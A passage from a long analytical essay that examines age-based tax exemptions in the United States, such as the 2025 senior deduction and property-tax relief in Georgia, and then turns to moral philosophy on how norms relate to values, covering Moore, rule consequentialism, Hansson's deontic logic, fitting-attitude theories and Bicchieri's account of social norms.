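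Estimates for the whole country show a similar pattern. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, expects fewer than half of older adults to gain anything. About 99 per cent of those with incomes of $24,000 or less will get nothing, while more than 95 per cent of those with incomes of roughly $130,000 to $190,000 will gain. The average tax cut across all older adults is about $450.

Government figures seem to contradict this, but they probably include many people who owed no tax anyway and so saved nothing by claiming the deduction. The U.S. Treasury (2026) announced in *Over 53 Million Filers Claimed At Least One of President Trump's Signature ...* that over 30 million seniors had claimed the deduction by mid-April, deducting over $7,500 on average. Since the limit is $6,000 per person, the Treasury must have counted tax returns, many of them from couples. People aged 65 and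 over filed about 30.7 million returns for 2022, so nearly every older filer seems to have claimed the deduction.

Analysts agree that the poorest older people gain almost nothing from the deduction, but they differ on who gains most. Li, in *The OBBBA Senior Deduction Is Poorly Targeted Tax Relief*, finds that the benefit goes mainly to the second and third fifths of the income distribution. Gleckman, in *Correcting the Social Security Administration About The Big Budget Bill*, finds that people between the 60th and 80th percentiles, with incomes of about $80,000 to $130,000, gain most, saving around $1,100 each. If Li is right, most of the money goes to people below the 70th percentile, and the deduction probably lowers the Gini index slightly. If Gleckman is right, the largest gains go to people on both sides of the 70th percentile, and the index could rise or fall. An exemption can therefore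 make the whole population slightly more equal while giving almost nothing to its poorest older people.

The Peterson Foundation, which campaigns against government debt, cites an official estimate that the deduction will cost $91 billion over four years. If Congress extends it, the cost could reach $220 billion by 2034. These calculations leave out the people who will eventually repay the borrowed money, most of whom are under 65 now.

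### Property tax and state income tax

American states and local governments give older residents further tax relief. Davis and Byerly-Duke found that every state with an income tax favours older people in some way, and that the median state taxes them about a third less than younger families with similar incomes. They estimate that this cost $48 billion in 2023, or about 9 per cent of what these taxes would otherwise raise. In Illinois, which does not tax retirement income, almost 60 per cent of the benefit goes to people with more than $175,000 a year. Both the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, where Davis and Byerly-Duke work, and the right-leaning Tax Foundation, where Li works, object that people with the same income pay different amounts and that the relief does not reach the people who need it most.

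Many states also let older owners pay less property tax, a yearly charge on the value of a home that helps fund local services such as schools. Here it is harder to say who counts as equal. A retired widow and a young surgeon might own identical houses, but the same tax would take a much larger share of the widow's income. A sceptic about age exemptions could accept relief for the widow but ask why a young cleaner who inherited an identical house should pay the full amount.

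Georgia has a wide variety of these exemptions. *Age-Based Property Tax Exemptions in Georgia*, by Banzhaf, Mickey and colleagues, documents a steady increase in how many places offer them and how much they cover, especially for school taxes. Since January 2025, Atlanta Public Schools has exempted $100,000 of a home's assessed value for owners aged 65 and over whose net income, combined with their spouse's, is no more than $100,000. Atlanta Civic Circle describes a ballot measure in the neighbouring Fulton County school district that would exempt half of a home's assessed value for certain owners aged 70 and over.

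A fixed exemption and a percentage exemption distribute savings differently. Suppose the school tax is 2 per cent of assessed value and two older owners have homes assessed at $120,000 and $600,000. Exempting $100,000 saves each of them $2,000. Exempting half the value saves the first owner $1,200 and the second $6,000. Both rules favour older people over younger ones, but the percentage rule also gives the largest savings to those with the most valuable homes.

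Some rules favour older people without mentioning age. According to the Georgia Department of Revenue's *Property Tax Homestead Exemptions*, a number of counties freeze a home's taxable value for as long as the owner lives there, and only some of them add an age or income test. Someone who bought a house in 1990 gains far more from a freeze than someone who bought the house next door last year, and people who bought in 1990 are now mostly old. A search for rules that mention seniors would therefore miss one of the larger benefits older owners receive.

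### The stated purposes

Lawmakers have given several reasons for these rules, and each links them to a value in a different way. The oldest dates from 1948, when, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Additional Standard Tax Deduction for the Elderly*, Congress gave older taxpayers an extra exemption because their incomes were small and, since they no longer worked, they could not earn more when prices rose. The value behind this is concern for people in need, but the exemption follows from it only if we also assume that old people are poor and that inflation makes them poorer.

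Both premises are less true than they were. Social Security benefits have risen automatically with prices since 1975, though many private pensions still do not. Li cites research finding that older Americans' average living standards are at least as high as those of working-age adults. People aged 65 and over filed 14 per cent of tax returns in 2008 and reported 15 per cent of the income. In 2022 they filed 19 per cent and reported 22 per cent. These figures overstate older people's incomes because many of the poorest don't file a return, but they still show that older people's incomes have risen relative to those of younger people.

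Congress has at times tried to bring the rule back into line with its purpose. In 1986 it replaced the extra exemption with a smaller deduction aimed at older people on low and moderate incomes. Its own researchers concluded, in an earlier version of their assessment reprinted in Tax Notes, that the deduction still failed the tests of equity. In 1983 Congress had decided to tax part of some people's Social Security benefits, partly because it thought the benefits should be treated more like other retirement income. So a concern for fairness has produced opposing norms, a tax break for older people in 1948 and a new tax on some pensioners in 1983.

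Property tax relief is also meant to let older people stay in their homes, and there is some evidence that it works. Bluestone and Warner (2019), in *Age Based Property Tax Exemptions Effects on Home Prices and Migration of Older Homeowners*, say research on how taxes affect older owners' moves is mixed, but cite Shan's finding that higher property taxes make older households more likely to move. Banzhaf, Mickey and Patrick (2021), in *Age-Based Property Tax Exemptions*, used records from 1970 to 2010 and found that exemptions significantly increased the number of older homeowners. Some of that increase came from people choosing where to live, so not all of it represents owners who would otherwise have lost their homes. They also found that exemptions led older households to consume more housing, which goes beyond helping them stay in the homes they have.

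If the only aim were to let older people stay in their homes, a cheaper rule would be enough. The Tax Foundation suggests letting older owners defer the tax. They could then leave it unpaid until they sold the house or died, so nobody would have to move for lack of cash. Heirs would be the main people worse off than under an exemption. A legislature that still preferred an exemption would probably have another aim, such as helping people leave their houses to their children, or might expect older voters to dislike having a debt on the house.

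A third justification is that older owners have already paid school taxes for decades, and their children have left school. Steuerle's *And Equal (Tax) Justice for All?* adds individual equity, roughly a person's claim to the rewards of his or her own efforts, to horizontal and vertical equity, and this argument seems to appeal to it. But the argument would support a rule based on years of payment, since a 55-year-old may have paid Fulton County school taxes for thirty years, while someone who moved there at 64 has contributed little. The proposed Fulton exemption requires owners to have lived in their homes for five of the last six years, which is only a small part of a working life.

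The contribution argument also leaves out what older people received. Davis and Byerly-Duke point out that today's retirees benefited from public services, including affordable colleges, that their elders' taxes helped to pay for. Only 11 states gave a tax break for private pensions in 1977, compared with 27 in 2023, so those elders had fewer exemptions of their own. Younger workers now pay for the larger exemptions with no guarantee of receiving them when they retire. This makes the exemptions difficult to defend as equal treatment over a whole life.

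### Older people's votes

A less flattering explanation is that older people vote. Two days after the new deduction became law, Don't Mess With Taxes' *New senior bonus tax deduction benefits growing U.S. population segment* (2025) attributed it to older people being the most reliable voters. Thomson Reuters expects Congress to find it hard to let the deduction lapse after 2028, because so many voters are near or over 65.

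The history of the deduction supports this view up to a point. It began as a promise in Donald Trump's 2024 campaign to end taxes on Social Security. Congress passed the deduction instead, and Gleckman lists who it leaves out. People under 65 get nothing, even if they live on Social Security because of a disability. About one in five beneficiaries was under 65 in December 2023. Older people who were already too poor to owe tax get nothing either. Lawmakers concerned about people on fixed incomes would have given both groups high priority. But Durante, in *How Does the Additional Senior Deduction Compare to No Tax on Social Security?*, finds that the original promise would have given the richest fifth more than the deduction does, and the poorest fifth still nothing. The deduction's income limits suggest that Congress cared somewhat about who gained, or at least about the cost.

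The law's sponsors describe it differently. The Senate Finance Committee's *New and Immediate Relief for America's Seniors* presents the tax cuts as overwhelmingly for the working class. It illustrates the deduction with a single 70-year-old woman with an income of $50,000 and a married couple with an income of $100,000, all of whom can claim the full amount. People like them are also a large group of voters, so the examples fit either explanation.

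Tax relief for older owners may also be a way of keeping their support for school spending. In *Buying Their Votes?*, Reback (2015) studied what happens to school budgets as a local population ages. Revenue fell substantially, except where the state paid part of older owners' property tax. The difference remained large even between neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which makes other regional differences a less likely explanation. An older owner probably has less reason to vote against an extra $100 of school tax if the state pays $50 of it. An exemption that looks like a favour to the old could therefore follow from concern for children's education, given the further premise that older voters would otherwise block the budget. This reasoning works only if the state pays. When a school district bears the cost itself, as Fulton's would, the exemption takes money directly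 from the schools.

Electoral explanations are the best evidence so far for the independence claim, since a norm that politicians adopt to win votes need not come from any value that the community shares. But politicians can only win votes with a rule that enough people accept, and the Tax Policy Center cites a poll in which the deduction for older adults was quite popular even though respondents generally opposed the law as a whole. Some of them may have supported the deduction out of respect or concern for older people, though many may not have known how few would gain. The evidence is also weakened by how broadly Riad and colleagues use "value", since they count a rich group's wish for more wealth as one of its values. By that standard, a pensioner who votes for a lower tax bill is also acting on a value, and the exemption comes from the values of a group within the community, though not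 from equality or a value that younger taxpayers share.

### An age test or an income test

Age makes some sense as a proxy for need on a bus, where passengers can't check one another's health. A tax office has better information about need, because income tax returns already show each taxpayer's income. In the four-person example, exempting everyone who earns 20 or less lowers the Gini index to 0.20, regardless of who is old. An exemption based on age gives the same result only if the two poorest people are the old ones. Davis and Byerly-Duke conclude that a tax based on ability to pay needs no special rules for age.

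Many rules combine an age test with an income test. Virginia gives people aged 65 and over a $12,000 exemption if their income is below $50,000, or $75,000 for a married couple, and Atlanta's school exemption works similarly. Adding an income limit to an age rule improves vertical equity because it stops money from going to rich older people. It doesn't improve horizontal equity, because a 40-year-old cleaner with the same low income still pays the full tax. Only dropping the age condition would fix that. Idaho comes close, since people of any age can claim a credit to offset the sales tax on groceries, although older people get somewhat more.

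The form of the relief matters as much as the test. A poor pensioner who owes no income tax gets nothing from a deduction, however carefully lawmakers set the limits. A refundable credit would help her, because the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. If Congress meant the 2025 deduction to help older people on small incomes, it could have used a refundable credit instead, which was already a well-known option.

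Income tests, however, penalise people for earning more. Under Atlanta's rule, an owner whose income rises from $100,000 to $100,001 loses the whole exemption, worth up to $2,000 at the illustrative rate of 2 per cent. A gradual reduction avoids the sudden loss but raises the tax on each extra dollar. For example, a single older person taxed at 22 per cent who earns another $100 above the $75,000 limit loses $6 of the new deduction, and so pays $23.32 in tax on the $100 instead of $22. Li objects to this effect and to the extra paperwork.

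Income can also be a poor sign of need. Withdrawals from a Roth retirement account are generally tax-free after age 59 and a half, so someone with millions in one may report very little income. A retired couple who own their house outright may live more comfortably on $40,000 than a young family who spend half that income on rent. An income test that ignored wealth would treat these two households the same, and on average it would probably err in favour of older people, who have had longer to save. A legislature that cared only about need would also have to look at assets and housing costs, which is much more intrusive than checking someone's age.

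## Defining duty through goodness, and goodness through duty

Deriving a norm about seats or taxes from a value required extra premises, such as how closely age correlates with frailty or how poor older people are. Those premises were mostly factual, but someone who knew all the facts would still need a link between what is good and what people ought to do. Some philosophers have tried to supply that link by defining duty as whatever brings about the most good, or goodness as whatever people ought to favour. Their conclusions are about what people really ought to do and what is really good. A community can be wrong about both, so those conclusions don't apply directly to its norms and values.

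### Duty as whatever does the most good

The British philosopher G. E. Moore defined duty through goodness in *Principia Ethica* (1903). In the chapter *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, he describes our duty as the action that "will cause more good to exist in the Universe than any possible alternative". An action is permissible as long as no alternative would cause more good. Moore accepts that the end then always justifies the means. For him, people ought to do justice though the heavens fall only if the good gained for the universe outweighs the loss of the heavens.

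He reaches this definition by elimination. To call an action our absolute duty, he thinks, is to call it unique in value. This can't mean that the action is the only valuable thing in the world, or the most valuable, because then there could be only one duty, and people have many. He concludes that it means the whole world will be better if we do this action than if we do anything else. But someone who thinks that promises bind us whatever the results would deny that a duty has to be unique in value.

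Bertrand Russell soon used one of Moore's arguments against Moore's definition of duty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) recounts. Moore had argued that "good" can't mean "pleasant", because people who call pleasure good are making a claim that others can dispute, not just repeating that pleasure is pleasure. Russell objected that if Moore's definition were right, "we ought to do what will produce the most good" would mean only that what will produce the most good will produce the most good. Moore gave up the definition, and in *Ethics* (1912) he treated "ought" as a separate concept, though he still found it self-evident that the right action is always the one that does most to promote the good.

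After this retreat, duties follow from goodness only if we add the premise that we should produce as much good as possible, which people can accept or reject. Deriving norms from a community's values requires a similar premise. People who value equality might believe that everyone should do as much as possible to increase it, or only that nobody should reduce it. Those beliefs would lead to very different norms.

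Moore's later position is a form of consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends on how good its results are. Many people find this hard to reconcile with ordinary prohibitions. Portmore (2023) describes a type of prohibition, often called a constraint, that forbids an act even when doing it would stop two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable. Suppose a bank clerk could let a friend jump the queue so blatantly that the manager would clamp down and stop two colleagues from doing the same for their friends. One unfair act is better than two, so a consequentialist who counts only the unfair acts has to recommend letting the friend jump the queue. Most people would say that the clerk should not do it. Portmore, who defends a version of consequentialism, acknowledges that philosophers often see such cases as a decisive objection.

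Acts beyond duty cause a different problem, because if anything less than the best is wrong, nobody can do more than duty requires. A passenger who gives up his seat and then carries an old woman's suitcase to her door seems to have done something generous. On Moore's account, if carrying the suitcase was the best thing he could have done, only giving up the seat would have been wrong. A consequentialist could require only results that are good enough, but a ranking of results doesn't show how good is good enough. In *Fittingness*, Chappell (2012) describes a more radical version of consequentialism that drops "right" and "wrong" and only calls some acts better than others. This version avoids the objection but leaves no norms to derive.

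### Choosing rules by their results

Rule consequentialists ask which moral code would do the most good if people generally adopted it, and count an action as wrong if that code forbids it. This helps with both objections. A code that let clerks favour friends whenever they thought it would do good overall would probably work badly, and a code that demanded the best possible action every minute would exhaust people. Rule consequentialism is also much closer to how people defend a rule about priority seats. They claim that the rule works well enough across thousands of journeys, not that each seat goes to the person who needs it most.

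The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* lists "rule worship" among the objections. Suppose that giving seats to everyone over 65 does more good than any other rule passengers could apply at a glance. One evening the only person over 65 in the carriage is the fit tennis player, and the young man in the last seat has a torn ligament. The rule requires him to stand, although everybody can see his crutches and staying seated would do more good. It seems perverse to follow a rule adopted for its good results when breaking it would plainly have better ones.

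One could add an exception for people on crutches, another for people who feel faint, and others wherever they would do good. But a code with every such exception would forbid and permit exactly what ordinary consequentialism does, so the theory would no longer differ in its verdicts from the view it was supposed to replace. A defender can answer that a code's results include the difficulty of teaching and applying it. A seating rule with forty exceptions would confuse passengers and give selfish people an excuse, so the best code would have only a few. This seems right, but it doesn't help the young man, whose case is obvious.

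Another objection is that the theory is incoherent. If goodness justifies the rules, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also decide individual cases. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes the philosopher Eric Wiland, who finds the refusal to let it do so "rather arbitrary". The objection is weaker if the theory doesn't rest on a general aim of maximising the good. *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* considers several other supports for it, including contractualism, which bases morality on what people could agree to, and the search for a good fit between our principles and our judgments about cases. These supports protect the theory by deriving its norms from goodness together with something else, such as the importance of agreement.

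Communities often choose rules for the sake of a value, so rule consequentialism describes them rather well. But this way of deriving rules from values leaves a gap. Legislators who care about need can have an excellent reason to adopt an age rule, while a passenger who shares their value has no reason from that value alone to follow the rule when it clearly fails to serve need. He might follow it because others expect him to, or because he thinks people should respect rules they have agreed on, but those reasons go beyond the value itself.

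### Building the constraint into the ranking

Consequentialists can also keep evaluating individual actions but change how they rank outcomes. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) describes how to do this by treating whatever a rival theory counts as relevant to an action's rightness as relevant to the goodness of its outcome. The consequentialist then recommends the action with the best outcome and reaches the same verdicts as the rival. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, illustrates the method with an absolute ban on lying, which becomes the claim that each person should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

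Finite numbers are enough to represent a less absolute ban. Suppose I count a lie I tell now as −10 and anyone else's lie as −1. If lying once would prevent five other people from lying, the choice is between −10 and −5, and I should not lie. If it would prevent eleven other people from lying, the choice is between −10 and −11, and I should lie. These values have to differ from person to person, since you would count my lie as −1 and your own as −10. They also have to change over time. If I counted my lies next week as −10 each, I would have to lie today to prevent two of them, which the ban is meant to forbid.

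The arithmetic works, but the choice of −10 needs an explanation. If I chose it because I already believed that nobody may lie to prevent fewer than ten lies, then I have only restated a norm as a value. Schroeder thinks that this loses something important. Portmore grants that a utilitarian, a Kantian and a contractualist could agree about which acts are permissible and still disagree about why. If a contractualist thinks lying is wrong because it breaks an agreement that everyone could accept, assigning the lie a large negative number leaves out that explanation. It is also hard to believe that my lie today is ten times worse than the same lie from my neighbour. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that some constraints reflect people's inviolability, a status that no action can increase or reduce, so there is no quantity of it to rank.

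The philosopher James Dreier replies that the complaint is about words. In an example Schroeder quotes, one person agrees with John Rawls that equality doesn't make an outcome good but helps make the act that produces it right. Another says that equality is a good feature of outcomes and *therefore* helps make the act right. Dreier thinks they don't really disagree, because equality plays the same part in their decisions, and calling an outcome "better" means little more than that we should choose it. But he also accepts that one could rewrite every plausible moral theory as a theory of duties. If the translation works equally well in both directions, it can't show that norms come from values.

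So the recipe usually builds norms into values, although it needn't. Portmore (2023) combines consequentialism with a Kantian theory of value. If we could explain the value of persons without mentioning what nobody may do to them, a constraint that followed from that value would really be derived from it. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* offers a way to avoid giving each person a separate ranking, which would remove some of the oddity. People would instead assess outcomes from a first-person perspective ("I lie" rather than "somebody lies"). But the paper presents this perspective as the feature that non-consequentialist theories use to produce constraints, so the proposal doesn't obviously derive norms from values.

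Hiding a norm inside a value is even easier with communities. A modeller who sees a community serve older people first can add a value called "older people come first", give it enough weight, and derive the norm from it. Any norm could be derived this way, including one that serves left-handed people first. To show that a value produced a norm, we need evidence of the value that doesn't come from the norm itself. Taiwan's change to its law on priority seats is a fairly good example. Concern for need explains both why legislators kept priority seats and why they took older people off the list, whereas a value tailored to the old list would have given them no reason to change it.

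### Hansson's ranking of actions

Sven Ove Hansson (2002), in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, proposes a looser connection, in which values restrict norms without selecting them. The paper starts from a problem in deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission. In the standard version, an action is obligatory if it occurs in all the ideal ways things could go. It follows that whatever an obligation logically entails is also obligatory. If I ought to take a boat without its owner's consent and use it to rescue someone who is drowning, then I ought to take a boat without its owner's consent, which sounds wrong as a separate duty. Similarly, if I ought to post a letter, then I ought to post it or burn it, since posting it is one way of doing one or the other.

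Hansson drops the ideal alternatives and ranks actions directly. He gives two examples to show that an action can be at least as good as an obligatory one without being obligatory itself. If you have borrowed a car and ought to return it on time, returning it on time, washed and with a full tank, would be better, but you have no duty to do that. If you ought to visit your sick aunt, visiting her and entering her flat with your left foot first is just as good, but nobody would call it obligatory.

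His own principle compares the *failures* to act. Write p ≥ q for "p is at least as good as q". Then:

If p is obligatory and not-p ≥ not-q, then q is obligatory.

For example, if you ought to work hard, and being drunk is worse than not working hard, then you ought not to be drunk. The car example no longer causes trouble. Failing to return the car on time is bad. Failing to return it on time, washed and refuelled is less bad, because that includes bringing it back promptly but dusty, which is perfectly all right. The duty to return the car on time therefore doesn't spread to washing it. The example also shows why Hansson can avoid the puzzle about the boat. He proves that duties are certain to spread to everything they entail only if a more specific action is never better than a less specific one. Returning the car clean is more specific than returning it, and better, so duties need not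 spread in this way.

Equivalently, whatever is at least as good as something permissible is itself permissible. To derive this from Hansson's principle, suppose that p is permissible and q ≥ p, but q is forbidden. Then not-q is obligatory. Failing at not-q means doing q, and failing at not-p means doing p. Since q ≥ p, the principle makes not-p obligatory too, so p is forbidden, which contradicts the assumption that p is permissible. The converse argument is similar.

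This leaves a lot of freedom. Hansson shows that if there are finitely many distinct actions and we can rank all of them, any set of duties that fits the ranking divides it with a line. The best forbidden action, f, marks that line, and p is obligatory exactly when not-p is no better than f (f ≥ not-p). The ranking doesn't determine where the line goes. People can draw several lines at once, since "must" is stricter than "ought", which is stricter than "should". Suppose a community ranks four ways of running a queue by equal treatment, from best to worst.

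| Way of running the queue | Must | Ought | Should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve people in order of arrival | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Serve people over 65 first | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Serve the clerk's friends first | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Refuse to serve immigrants | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

In this community, clerks *must* not turn immigrants away, *ought* not to favour their friends and *should* not give priority by age. Another community with the same ranking might not object to age priority. Knowing how much people value equal treatment therefore doesn't tell us whether they allow older people to go first.

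However, equal treatment alone could never require age priority, assuming that withholding priority is at least as good for equal treatment as giving it. If giving priority were obligatory, withholding it would be forbidden, and then giving it, which is no better, would be forbidden too. Brazilian law requires banks to serve older people first, so equal treatment can't be the requirement's only source, however strict or lenient the legislators were. Equal concern for people's needs is a more promising source, because it plausibly ranks giving priority above withholding it. Even then, the legislators could have set a less demanding standard and left priority as a courtesy.

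A ranking can't prevent contradictions between norms either. Hansson proves that for any complete and consistent ranking that compares an action with its omission, some set of norms fits the ranking yet requires both. This happens when people set the standard so high that neither is good enough, so even a community with a single value can have contradictory norms.

Norms also give some information about values. On the ranking in the table, a community that lets clerks serve their friends first has to let them serve older people first too. If it allows the first but forbids the second, it isn't judging queues by equal treatment, or at least not in this order. But a single norm only shows which actions fall on each side of a line. An observer who knew just the "must" norm would learn that turning immigrants away is the worst of the four, but nothing about the order of the other three. The three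 norms together show the whole order but not the reason for it, so the observer might still mistake equal treatment for another value that ranks the four in the same way.

Hansson's principle may be too weak for some purposes. If a nurse ought to be on the ward tonight, most people would conclude that she ought not to be at a party across town. This follows from Hansson's principle only if being at the party is no better than being absent from the ward. Being at the party might be better, since it at least gives somebody pleasure.

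He also leaves open how to get a ranking of actions from a ranking of outcomes, when an action could turn out in several ways. A very cautious person judges each action by its worst outcome, which means being indifferent between a worthless piece of paper and a ticket with an even chance of winning a million. Hansson's more flexible formula is

v(p) = δ · (best outcome of p) + (1 − δ) · (worst outcome of p),

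where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures optimism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an age rule could score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9 on equality of comfort, depending on who turns up, while order of arrival always scores 0.5. With δ = 0.3 the age rule scores 0.41 and loses, and with δ = 0.6 it scores 0.62 and wins. Two communities could agree completely about equality and about the facts, and still rank the two rules in opposite orders because one of them is more hopeful.

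### Goodness as what people ought to favour

Henry Sidgwick, whose work Moore knew well, had defined the good as whatever one ought to desire. Later philosophers developed this idea into "fitting attitude" theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* surveys. The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano defined the good as "that which is worthy of love", using "love" to cover every kind of desire. A. C. Ewing called it the "fitting object of a pro attitude", where pro attitudes include desire, approval and admiration.

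Such theories are attractive because they explain what good things have in common. Pleasure, knowledge, beauty and friendship don't resemble one another much, but it makes sense to want or admire all of them. The theories also allow for mistaken responses. If being funny means *meriting* amusement, rather than just amusing most people, then everyone could laugh at a joke that wasn't funny.

In T. M. Scanlon's closely related "buck-passing" account, something is good if it has other properties that give us reasons to respond to it in certain ways, and its goodness adds no further reason. For example, if I want a warm bath because it would be pleasant, the fact that it would be good doesn't give me a second reason to want it. Like the fitting attitude theorists, Scanlon explains value through reasons, but he is mostly concerned with reasons to act, and he doesn't claim that value depends on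 human attitudes.

To many people this seems backwards, since they think we should approve of pleasure *because* it is good. W. D. Ross also objected that defining "good" as "worthy of admiration" is circular, because admiring something involves thinking that it is good. To avoid this, the theories need attitudes that we can describe without mentioning goodness. That may be possible for amusement or simple fear, but it is much harder for approval, since approving of something seems much like thinking it good.

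The most discussed objection is the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. In Roger Crisp's example, a demon threatens to punish you unless you desire a cup of mud. The threat gives you an excellent reason to desire the mud, but the mud is no better than before. If goodness were simply a matter of having reason to desire something, the threat would have made the mud good. The problem gets its name because a threat seems to be the wrong kind of reason to show that anything is good.

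One reply is to count only reasons that concern the object. This includes the mud's taste but excludes the demon's threat, which concerns your state of desiring the mud. Jokes are harder to sort because a joke's cruelty is a feature of the joke and may be a good reason not to be amused, but some philosophers deny that it makes the joke any less funny. Joseph Raz suggests asking which reasons you can follow directly. If someone convinced you that the mud was tasty and nutritious, you would start to want it. If you learned of the demon's threat, you would only want to want it, and might need hypnosis to acquire the desire. This test also has trouble with jokes, because people brought up to hate cruelty may stop laughing at a cruel joke that is hilarious by their own sense of humour.

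Chappell replies by distinguishing fitting attitudes from merely fortunate ones. Suppose a demon will reward you for believing that grass is purple. The belief would be fortunate, since you would gain from it, but it wouldn't be fitting, because the evidence is against it. In the same way, a desire for the mud would be fortunate but not fitting. Chappell treats fittingness as basic and uses it to explain fortunate attitudes, since a fortunate desire is one that it is fitting to want to have. This answers the objection, provided that we understand fittingness well enough to use it without a definition. Chappell also doubts that anyone could define fittingness through goodness. In a world ruled by demons who hated truth, it might be bad to believe what the evidence supports, but the belief would still fit the evidence.

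If a theory of this type is correct, we can still learn little from it about what a community values. Equality is good if favouring it is fitting, and a survey of people's attitudes can't show whether it is. People can also value something for the wrong kind of reason. For example, a candidate who would win more votes by sincerely favouring tax relief for older people has a reason to favour it, but the extra votes don't make the tax relief good policy.

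These theories also don't let anyone infer a community's values from its rules. They define goodness through norms about what people should desire or admire, whereas a law on queues governs what people do. A bank clerk can obey the law by serving older customers first without thinking any better of older people.

### Evaluative, deontic and fitting

Some philosophers have denied that evaluative and normative concepts are distinct. Tappolet discusses Rudolf Carnap, who thought that "killing is bad" was just the command "don't kill" in misleading grammatical form. Tappolet offers a linguistic test that separates the two kinds of concept, in addition to the differences in degree and conflict described earlier. We can say that Sophie acted courageously and energetically, but not that she acted "courageously, energetically, and obligatorily", because being obligatory isn't a way of acting. Evaluative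 words also apply to far more things. A knife, a soup or a sunset can be good, while duties concern what people do, believe or feel, or sometimes how the world ought to be. There are also many specific ways of being good, such as being generous, honest or admirable, and these often have a matching emotion, while the permissible has none.

Tappolet nevertheless finds plausible links between the two families. One is that a person ought to do something if and only if they can do it and it is the best of all the actions open to them. She points out that opponents of consequentialism can accept this link, despite its resemblance to consequentialism, if they count an action as "best" partly because it respects the person's duties. Their ranking of actions would then depend partly on norms, much as it does in Portmore's recipe. Another link is that something is good if and only if it gives us reasons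 to act and to respond favourably. Because such links run in both directions, she concludes that neither family of concepts is more basic than the other.

These contrasts don't make norms independent of values. As Berker noted about consequentialism, duty can depend on goodness and still be a different thing. He also thinks there is a third family, fittingness. If a rescue centre has thirty lovable cats, nobody is required to love every one of them, so "lovable" can't mean that we have to love them. It can't just mean that we may love them either, since I may also tie my right shoe before my left, and nothing about my shoes calls for that. The cats *merit* love, which is more than a permission but not a requirement. Fittingness also differs from duty because it doesn't depend on the alternatives. A candidate can be worth hiring whoever else applies, but whether an employer ought to hire her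 depends on the other applicants.

He argues that fittingness isn't a type of goodness either. Something can fall between good and bad, but an emotion can't fall between fitting and unfitting, because "unfitting" just means "not fitting". If he is right, Brentano and Ewing didn't define goodness through duty, because worthiness of love isn't a duty to love. The encyclopedia entry on fitting attitudes classes the theories as attempts to explain values through "ought", but this is explicitly not the "ought" of moral obligation. The dispute may therefore be partly about how to use the word "deontic".

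This third category suits some everyday attitudes to older people better than "norm" or "value" does. When a young man gives up his seat to an older person, thanks are fitting, though few people would call them compulsory. Similarly, those who say that older people deserve respect usually mean that respect is fitting. They aren't only describing a rule about seats, and they aren't asking for as much respect in the world as possible. A model with one list of rules and another of quantities to increase would distort their view by putting it in either.

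## Norms that most members of a community do not endorse

On Hansson's account, an observer who knows what a community forbids can infer part of how it ranks actions. This inference works only if the norms reflect the ranking that people actually hold. But people can follow a norm without endorsing it by their own values, because they think everybody else supports it. An observer who inferred the community's values from such a norm could get them backwards.

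### Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, defines social norms by what people prefer and what they expect of one another. She means informal rules, not laws. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people meet two conditions:

1. They know that the rule exists and applies to a certain kind of situation.
2. They prefer to follow it in that situation, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to.

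Some people will conform to a norm just because others expect them to. Some must also believe that someone might punish or reward them. People also differ in how many others must expect them to conform before they do.

The proviso separates social norms from habits and moral convictions. Someone who brushes her teeth every morning would continue if everyone else stopped. Someone who morally objects to killing would still object where killing was common, though Bicchieri accepts that even strong commitments can give way.

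Neither condition requires anyone to approve of what the rule demands. Suppose ten colleagues stay in the office until seven every evening. Each thinks this is pointless and would rather leave at five, but will stay if she believes that at least six of the others stay and expect her to. Each sees the other nine at their desks, so all ten stay. If they had all been leaving at five, each would have seen the others go and left too. The same people with the same values could therefore keep up either practice, and an observer who saw them working late might wrongly conclude that they valued long hours.

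Members of a community could tell one another that they do not endorse a norm, but their conformity makes the disagreement hard to see. Bicchieri imagines a community in which most women dislike wearing a veil. Each of them takes the other women's veils as a sign of religious conviction, thinks she is the exception and says nothing. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

Observers sometimes can't see a norm because people avoid situations where they would have to follow it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share. They also mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return. Someone who looked only for acts of sharing would have missed the norm that explained this secrecy.

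People who visibly cooperate may have different motives. Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. She ranks the four outcomes for players with different motives, and those rankings imply the following choices.

| What the player cares about | Expects the other to cooperate | Expects the other to defect | Knows the other will do the opposite |
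|---|---|---|---|
| Her own money | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Only the other player's welfare | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Both players' welfare | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Following a norm of cooperation | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

The last three players behave identically when everyone expects cooperation. Only the unusual situation in the final column distinguishes the player who cares about both people's welfare from the one who merely follows the norm, though a real person might have both motives. Bicchieri suggests running this situation as an experiment. Such situations are rare outside a laboratory, so an observer who wants to know what people value will usually have to ask them in private, or change their beliefs about others and see whether they act differently.

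### Saudi men and women's work outside the home

For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh in October 2017, in groups of about 30 from the same area. All had at least some college education, and the average participant knew 15 of the other 29 men in his group. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

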